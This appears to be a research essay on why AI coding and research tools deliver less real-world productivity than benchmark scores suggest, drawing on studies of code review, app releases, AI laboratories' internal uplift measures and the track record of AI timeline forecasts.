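| 90% | 2.5x | 5.3x | 10x |

Tripling the speed of 60% of the work saves more time than doing 30% of it instantly. A coding benchmark can at best help a forecaster estimate k, the speedup on the affected work, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about p, the share of work affected.

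The law assumes that the other work doesn't grow. Suppose reviewing took two of the original ten hours and now takes 49% more effort, which is Chen and Stratton's figure for the increase in how long reviews last, used here as a stand-in for effort. The total is then about nine hours instead of eight, and the speedup shrinks from 1.25x to 1.11x. Engineers also don't necessarily spend the time they save on the bottleneck. Chen and Stratton suggest in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* that engineers may not be coding less.

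Demirer and colleagues fit a more flexible model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. If the output from below rises by a factor A, this stage's output rises by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. They chose these numbers to fit the autocomplete results. For 3.28 times as many lines, the formula gives 1.55 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and, three stages later, 1.09 times as many releases. The measured factors were 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10.

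Even if A is infinite at the first stage, the same formula gives only 9% more releases. On this model, autocomplete had already raised releases by about as much as faster code-writing ever could. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also be helping with later stages. A model with two adjustable numbers fitted to five data points is weak evidence by itself, but the agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests were also well above what it predicts from faster code-writing alone. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the finished product as tools improve.

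### Can firms get round the review bottleneck?

At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

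There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and 21% of them received commented reviews, so the number of commented reviews rose to about 1.7 times its original level. Careful human review therefore grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. If the company had kept requiring careful review for the same share of pull requests, output might have grown to about 1.7 times its original level instead of 3.1 times.

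It is harder to say whether the company lost anything by this. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. A collapse in quality should have shown up in at least one of these measures, but slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to extend, would not. In open-source projects, however, *Who Finishes the Job?* found that agents' merged pull requests needed later fixes more often than people's.

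Slow reviewers can explain lost output at a firm that requires careful review, but not on projects where nobody else looks at the code. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations with AI projects, reports a human review rate of about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI and typically 8 points lower for those with them. The difference disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

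### More apps, no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in app stores. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps in Google's Android store increased after a long decline, but there was no increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

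Yet the new apps together got no more use in their first three months than earlier ones had. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and Demirer and colleagues infer that the extra apps reach hardly anyone. That inference goes a little too far, because more apps may be finding a small audience even though total use is flat. If the share were still 86% at 100,000 new apps a month, about 14,000 would get at least ten ratings, against at most 10,500 before.

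Flat app use has at least two possible explanations. AI may help people write and publish apps without helping them make good ones. Or the apps may be as good as ever, but there may be too little user attention and too few prominent search positions in the stores for twice as many. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Only the first would indicate a gap in what AI can do. App stores also don't cover software that companies build for themselves, which doesn't depend on users discovering it.

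### Adoption lag or lack of capability?

If output is low because people haven't learned to use AI well, it should keep rising even while the model stays the same. If the model is the limit, output should jump when a better one arrives. He and colleagues couldn't separate these two causes with their data. They saw output rise with accumulated use, which looks like learning, but three major models came out during the same months. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

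Demirer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by looking only at people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits fell and levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues therefore credit better models more than practice. The autocomplete comparison supports this only modestly, since accepting suggestions takes little learning. These results all concern commits, so they don't show whether getting more finished products depends on better models or on firms reorganising.

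An AI tool's average benefit can be small because people seldom use it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a randomised trial at UCLA, with 238 doctors, of two AI tools that listen to appointments and draft the notes. One tool, Nabla, cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%, but doctors used the tools in only 30% to 34% of visits. If Nabla saved no time in visits where doctors didn't use it, it saved about 30% in visits where they did.

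Adoption lag may not explain all of the missing two-thirds, because some of the non-use may have been a sensible response to the tool's limits. Doctors probably used the tool where it helped most. They didn't strongly agree that its notes were as good as their own, and the notes sometimes contained clinically significant errors. The other tool, DAX, had no clear effect. Lobentanzer lists partial adoption and the work of checking AI output as separate causes of disappointing results, but here the checking may well have contributed to the partial adoption.

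Low adoption among programmers is a poor explanation for gains failing to reach finished products. In a 2026 survey, more than 70% of developers reported using AI every day. The work around programmers may still lag. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, the researchers say human-led steps late in development hold back the gains, and they expect better AI to ease that bottleneck. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, thinks that agents such as Claude Code are too recent to show up in economic statistics.

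### What revenue can show

AI developers' revenue suggests that useful AI is spreading much faster. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put it near $70 billion in late September. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

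None of these figures is audited. Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year. The Axios figure comes from unnamed sources and the Reuters figure from a single unnamed source. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks is hard to believe, unless the earlier number was out of date or the two reports counted different things. The growth since 2024 is so large that a big error in the latest figure would not eliminate it.

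Revenue shows that customers expect AI to be worth its price, but a small productivity gain can justify that price. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code reached $856 a month per developer. If a developer costs an employer $15,000 a month (an assumed figure), the tool pays for itself once it adds about 6% to her useful work. A company could therefore rationally spend that much whether AI made her 10% more productive or twice as productive.

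Revenue can also grow much faster than output. The $856 was up from $42 nine months earlier, a twentyfold rise, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Some of the new spending replaced spending on Cursor, but anyone who measured usefulness by this customer's bills would still have greatly overstated its growth.

Customers may also be mistaken about how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial were about their own speed. A mandate like the one at the company in He and colleagues' study creates spending before anyone has measured a benefit. But the longer customers keep paying, the less likely it is that they are paying only because they expect a benefit. Revenue can also understate AI's value, because many people would pay more than they are charged.

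### Earnings and adoption across the economy

Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that gains on individual tasks were large but that the picture for whole firms was more complicated. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, fits that description. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

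That 37% is a weak test of usefulness. It counts firms that report an effect of any size, so it would stay the same if the gain at every one of them rose from 1% to 10%. Earnings can also stay flat while output grows. If all the firms in an industry get the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices, and a firm that spends its savings on more AI won't show a profit from them yet. Still, the lack of growth in the 37% figure is evidence against the idea that useful AI was quickly reaching firms that had seen no benefit before.

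The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows slow growth too. The share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years, though new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. The survey also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank.

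AI revenue can grow rapidly even while the number of firms using AI, as measured by the Census, rises slowly. AI companies also sell to consumers and foreign customers, which the Census series leaves out, and the series doesn't rise when a firm already using AI increases its spending twentyfold. Much of the recent revenue growth could come from existing business customers using far more AI.

### How each camp reads the evidence

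The drop from a 180% rise in commits to a 30% rise in releases is consistent with the view of forecasters who think the gap is large. In their view, benchmarks measure the stage AI is best at, and most of what makes software valuable happens at other stages. If the remaining work is deciding what to build and judging whether it is good, then the argument that AI improves more slowly at skills that are hard to check applies to it. The bottleneck would then be a gap in trend, with AI improving more slowly at this work than at the work benchmarks measure.

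Forecasters who think the gap is small can cite the same table, in which autocomplete raised releases by 10% and interactive agents added another 20% within about three years. The company described by He and colleagues moved most of its checking to AI within months without an obvious fall in quality, which suggests that habit caused some of the human bottleneck. On this reading, the shortfall is largely a lag in adoption, which adds only a fixed delay to a forecast.

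Amdahl's law makes the disagreement hard to settle with output data. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, output rises tenfold, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold. Modest gains today are therefore consistent both with very large gains soon after AI takes over the last few human tasks and with those tasks limiting output for decades. The data do rule out the claim that a tripling of coding speed has already tripled the supply of useful software.

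These findings are less informative about AI companies' own research. A tool that a laboratory builds for its staff doesn't need an app-store ranking or outside customers, so weak demand can't hold it back. But somebody still has to choose which experiments to run and decide whether to believe the results.

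## How large is the gap inside AI laboratories?

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on what AI does inside a few AI companies. Milestones such as the superhuman coder refer to those companies' own programming, and many forecasters expect progress to speed up once AI does much of that work. These companies adopt AI tools with almost no delay, so slow adoption can't explain much of any gap between benchmark scores and usefulness there.

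Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current models can already handle much of this work. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) points out that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours. Such tasks are well within the 12-hour horizon METR estimated for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt's comparison implies a horizon of 4 to 6 hours for tasks picked at random inside AI companies. Tasks of a few hours would fit within that too, but only at 50% success.

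Outsiders have few ways to check how large the gap is inside AI laboratories. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds existing benchmarks insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and notes that other evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released a good deal in 2026, but their figures measure very different things.

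### Anthropic's four measures

| What Anthropic measured | Date | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of merged code | May 2026 | Over 80% | Attributing lines of code |
| Share of research and development that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | 26% | AI ratings on a six-level scale |
| Uplift reported by research staff | March 2026 | 4x (median) | Poll of 130 employees |
| Speed of research compared with having no AI | August 2026 | Under 2x | The company's overall judgement |

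According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, its part was 6.4 times the 2024 total and the rest was 1.6 times. Most of Claude's code therefore added to what people used to write rather than replacing it.

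Some of the extra code was useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes didn't save four years of work. In METR's terms, this is uplift on new tasks. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

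The R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who does the work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, "leads", it can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Claude didn't reach AL5 in any area.

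A task can move from AL3 to AL4 after a modest improvement, so a jump from 1% to 26% doesn't necessarily mean a huge change in productivity. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 minutes directing Claude through a task and now spends 30 minutes writing one good prompt and checking the result. The task may now count as one that Claude leads, though the engineer has saved only ten minutes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work.

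In the March poll, employees compared what they produced using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This excludes the extra projects that inflate the code figures. The median answer was about 4x. Seven months earlier, staff surveys had put coding uplift at 1.25x, and some forecasters now extrapolate from this rise. If staff overestimated by the same factor both times, their uplift more than tripled. But they may have overestimated more in March because they were excited about an unusually good model.

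METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised how the company surveys its staff, recommending a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers, and that Anthropic's argument overlooks how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. For example, an employee could truthfully say that Claude can't replace her even if she gets twice as much done with it.

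Anthropic estimates a speedup much smaller than 4x for its research as a whole. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. A September system card (a company's published account of a model's abilities and risks) also reported no sustained twofold speedup. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and could no longer show how much better new models were.

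### How can all four be true?

A calculation with the index shows how AI can take part in nearly all the work without doubling the speed of research. It starts with work that would take people 100 hours without AI, and treats Anthropic's percentages as shares of those hours. Claude leads 26 of them and collaborates on 64, and the other 10 take as long as before. If supervising the work Claude leads takes a fifth of the original time, or about 5 hours, the total depends mostly on how much time collaboration saves on the 64 hours.

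| Speedup on collaborative work | Hours needed | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 1.3x |
| 1.5x | 58 | 1.7x |
| 2x | 47 | 2.1x |
| 4x | 31 | 3.2x |

The overall speedup stays below 2x as long as the collaborative work speeds up by less than about 1.8x, which is quite plausible for work that someone has to direct closely.

The last row shows why the survey is harder to reconcile. If staff did four times as much on everything Claude helps with, the overall speedup would be well above 2x. The dates make the problem worse, because the company still put the speedup below 2x five months after staff answered the survey, and Claude had improved in between.

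The gap exists partly because people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and the same error would reduce a reported 4x to about 2.7x. Anthropic cites METR's research as one reason to think the true uplift was "somewhat lower" than its staff reported.

The rest may come from the difference between speeding up a person's output and speeding up a laboratory's research. An experiment that needs a week of computing still takes a week, even if Claude wrote the code in ten minutes. Code also has to wait for human review, which Anthropic names as a new bottleneck, and Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. If a third of the time it takes to get a research result stays the same and AI makes the rest 2.7 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the result arrives about 1.7 times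 as fast.

So Claude can write most of the code, lead a quarter of the work and leave staff feeling four times as productive, while research moves less than twice as fast as it would without AI. The under-2x figure is a judgement, because nobody can observe Anthropic doing the same research without AI. Anthropic also has some reason to prefer a low number, since the same report concludes that the company's models don't meet the threshold for additional safeguards.

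### Fifty-two times as fast on a test

Anthropic also has its own benchmark, in which each new model must speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Claude is far better than people at this task, yet Anthropic's research as a whole was still less than twice as fast months later. The comparison shows how little we can infer about research as a whole from an excellent score on one part of it. It doesn't give the size of the gap, because the 52x depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and the company warns against reading that figure as a real-world training speedup. The task is also very easy to verify.

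A newer claim, about real engineering, comes from a video that Anthropic made for investors before selling its shares to the public (transcribed in Willison 2026). Co-founder Tom Brown says that moving to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. When the company began using AMD's chips this year, he says, Mythos got Claude running on them in three days with almost no human help.

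If that is accurate, it is a very large speedup on work the company needed. The work was also a port, like the conversion of Bun to Rust. Claude already ran on three other families of chips, so the engineers had a working version to compare against. The claim comes from a video for investors, which is unlikely to include failed attempts, and "running" doesn't necessarily mean running as efficiently as on the older chips. Brown also predicts that Claude will be able to discover, entirely by itself, ways of training equally good models with less computing power.

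### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to research and which results to pursue. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completes these tasks only some of the time could qualify.

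OpenAI's staff use agents heavily. By mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The figure counts how long agents run, including time spent on failed attempts, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace.

Spending is as poor a measure of usefulness here as it was at the company in He and colleagues' study. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices by mid-August, up from about $150 in June on the chart that Willison describes. He guesses that researchers got access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A better model could well be worth more to them, but the rise in spending doesn't show that it was, because they don't pay for what they use.

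Some of OpenAI's other evidence is more persuasive because nobody was trying to produce it. Researchers post fewer requests for technical help in a main internal channel, and one team stopped holding office hours because attendance had fallen. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over these questions, so agents seem to have replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from each other. Researchers are also running more experiments, but AI can't be the only cause, because the company has much more computing power than in 2025.

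OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If agents had succeeded at a hypothetical 40% of these tasks, they would have completed fewer than 20% without help.

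An intervention can be minor, and a researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task has still saved most of a day. The intervention rate therefore matters much more to a forecast of when AI will work alone than to an estimate of uplift. OpenAI counts one short correction and a dozen long ones in the same category, so it is hard to know how much help these tasks needed.

### Fifteen minutes or three hours?

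In September 2026, Naam examined how often OpenAI's agents succeed on real research tasks of different lengths and concluded that their 80% time horizon had stayed near 15 minutes. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about 12 times as long, at 3 hours 6 minutes, although Naam gives 4 hours elsewhere. A 12-fold gap is about 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, a constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by 14 to 15 months.

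The two figures differ in more than task realism. METR timed people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take a person. METR's contractors also lacked an OpenAI researcher's knowledge of the project, so some of the twelvefold ratio may come from this difference in knowledge. METR tested one Anthropic model, while OpenAI's data cover whatever models its researchers were using each month.

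Human help biases the comparison the other way. METR's agents worked alone, but OpenAI's successes include tasks where a researcher helped. Without that help, the 80% horizon would presumably be even shorter.

The mix of tasks matters most for the trend. METR gives every model the same suite, but researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI reports that they are delegating longer and higher-level work. If they give better models harder problems, success rates can stay flat while ability rises, even on tasks of the same estimated length. A flat 80% horizon is therefore weaker evidence of slow progress than it would be on a fixed set of tasks.

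The choice of 80% also hides some progress. OpenAI later estimated that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. The 80% horizon could have been 15 minutes in both months despite this gain, because a curve of the type METR uses can pass through that point and either success rate, with the longer tasks placed at 2.8 hours.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
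| 80% horizon (assumed) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Success at 2.8 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 55 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes |

The 50% horizon would then have doubled about every five and a half months, somewhat slower than the benchmark trend. In this example, agents got much better at long tasks but still failed a fifth of the short ones. That could happen if agents mostly fail short tasks for reasons that better models don't fix, such as a vague request or a broken machine. Naam and a forecaster who prefers 50% horizons could both read the same data correctly and still disagree about whether there is a large gap in trend.

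Anthropic's data look more like fast progress. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks from Anthropic staff rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, and a session counted as a success only if the person didn't have to correct Claude. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions. Anthropic also sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, not by length, so the 76% can't be converted into a time horizon. The company says that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term.

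### What happens without a researcher to steer?

These company figures mostly describe agents working with a researcher who can step in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that help for almost all of a six-day project. In what they call a shadow evaluation, agents took on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors reviewed the results. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up or remember the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, rejected both results.

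The agents did the engineering almost unaided. People only fixed one bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the results came in, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators for predictions. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about errors expected the agents to hit some they couldn't resolve, so even specialists underrated the agents' engineering. They were closer on the papers' quality, giving a median 30% chance that one would earn at least a weak accept.

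The agents began with ideas much like the original authors', then gave up on them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which its reviewer called a "'proof by example' fallacy". Both tested their ideas on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially.

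Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the agents' software was not the main cause. They haven't yet tested Fable 5 or Opus 5, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

Anthropic got a different result when it gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents could see whether an idea had raised the score. The agents in the shadow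 evaluations had no such score. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models, so 97% overstated what the company could use.

An AI reviewer might supply the missing score. The agents' reviews of their own drafts caught many of the faults and never recommended acceptance. If such reviews can tell good research from bad, companies could use them to train agents to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviews can do this, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

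Anthropic has tested research judgement on a smaller scale. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and had another copy of Claude compare Claude's proposed next step with the researcher's. At these moments, when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds, Mythos Preview would win about 42%. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative than either score alone, because both models faced the same moments.

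Agents could speed up a company's research even if they can't manage six days alone. Someone who checked on the first agent after five hours could have told it to try its other ideas, and it could then have done the engineering for those too. The shadow evaluations are strong evidence that the agents tested couldn't replace a researcher, but they are much weaker evidence about how much the same agents could speed one up.

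How much AI could speed up research depends on how much of the work consists of such decisions. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, and estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, a human share of 9% would limit the speedup to 11x, and a share of 40% to 2.5x. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended, which can't be measured by counting agent hours or lines of code.

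## How have the forecasts fared, and what do forecasters measure now?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made dated predictions that its authors could soon check. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that takes one year in the scenario takes about a year and a half in reality.

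### The grading of *AI 2027*

The 65% is an average of measures that fared very differently. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October, a level the scenario had predicted for June. Computing power grew mostly on schedule.

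METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical 2025-model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that the forecasters had shared.

The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean grade is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of those predictions concern computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less central.

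Uplift, meaning the speedup of a company's AI software research as a whole and not of coding alone, did worse than most of the other measures. Part of the low grade comes from a revised starting value. The AI Futures Project said in a reply to readers that METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, had not yet come out when they wrote the scenario. Their estimate of uplift in late 2025 was therefore about what they had originally assumed for early 2025, although they think it rose considerably in between. They wrote that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

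The low grade seems a fair measure of the gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness. The forecasters followed AI closely and still overestimated how useful it was, until a study that timed developers led them to lower their estimate. But their error was about how useful AI was in early 2025, and it doesn't show that usefulness has grown slowly since.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. The rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the project also dropped some predictions from the grading: the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 computing predictions. Uplift was still far behind the other measures, again partly because of the revised starting value. The project's biggest error was about how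 much the public would worry about AI, which has little to do with what AI can do.

### Other forecasters' records

The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the gap, since OpenAI's later audit implies that no model could legitimately score much above 84%. They can't explain the miss in mid-2025, when the best score was almost ten points below that ceiling.

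Experts' forecasts have more often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks. It had already found the same on three older benchmarks.

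The experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench was too low, but only by about three problems. A reader pointed out that the set has only 15 hard problems, so the 14% forecast means about two correct answers and GPT-5.2's 33% means five. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI had already solved.

In its next survey of this kind, in April and May 2026, the institute asked experts about METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview's result of 3.1 hours came out before the survey closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Growing from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings,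 which would be complete by September 2027 even at METR's slower long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts must therefore have expected the trend to slow sharply.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters and now works at METR, also had to revise a forecast within weeks. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December if anyone could still measure it. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and put more weight on the suite's 19 tasks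 that take people over eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

### Which of these results concern usefulness?

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Scores |
| Survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Scores |
| Survey: OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Scores |
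| Experts: LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Scores |
| Experts: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Scores |
| Cotra: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Scores |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Usefulness, indirectly |
| Survey: revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Usefulness, indirectly |
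| *AI 2027*: uplift in AI research, end of 2025 | Well above early 2025 | About the level assumed for early 2025 | Usefulness |

Most of these results show only how well people predict scores. An underestimated score is evidence against a late automation date, such as 2050, if the forecaster chose that date because she expects models to improve slowly on tests. It doesn't affect her argument if she expects models to saturate the tests soon but thinks the tests leave out most of a job. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. It thinks he and Lifland disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards automation. In the survey, people with longer timelines predicted scores about as well as people with shorter ones.

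The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their definition requires AI to outperform very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, so the date depends on AI's usefulness as well as its benchmark scores. Their answers about time horizons suggest that many of them also expect scores to improve slowly. That expectation has held up poorly.

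On usefulness, uplift was lower than *AI 2027* had predicted, but revenue was higher than almost anyone had expected. Survey respondents underestimated revenue partly because of an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even from the correct baseline, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

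Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible counterexample. The support is stronger for his point about impressiveness, because the survey did not directly measure how useful AI was at work.

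### Why the forecasters moved away from time horizons

The AI Futures Project has changed what it extrapolates since *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive. The milestone is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with AI research, and for the chance that later doublings are easier. The estimate of the required horizon has to account for everything METR's tasks leave out, whereas *AI 2027* estimated separate gaps.

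With Lifland's inputs, the new model predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive about five years later than the time-horizon model behind *AI 2027* had predicted. Slower progress on METR's tasks explained only about 0.6 years of the difference. Most of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers, and from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.

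Kokotajlo was already nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend. He didn't know whether an Automated Coder would require an 80% time horizon of one month or one of 100 years. The longer horizon is about 1,200 times the shorter, or about ten doublings. If each doubling takes four months, this uncertainty alone spans more than three years.

Assuming steady doublings instead of accelerating ones mattered even more, moving Kokotajlo's date from 2029 to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for this sensitivity. Changing only the parameter that sets whether doublings get easier could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

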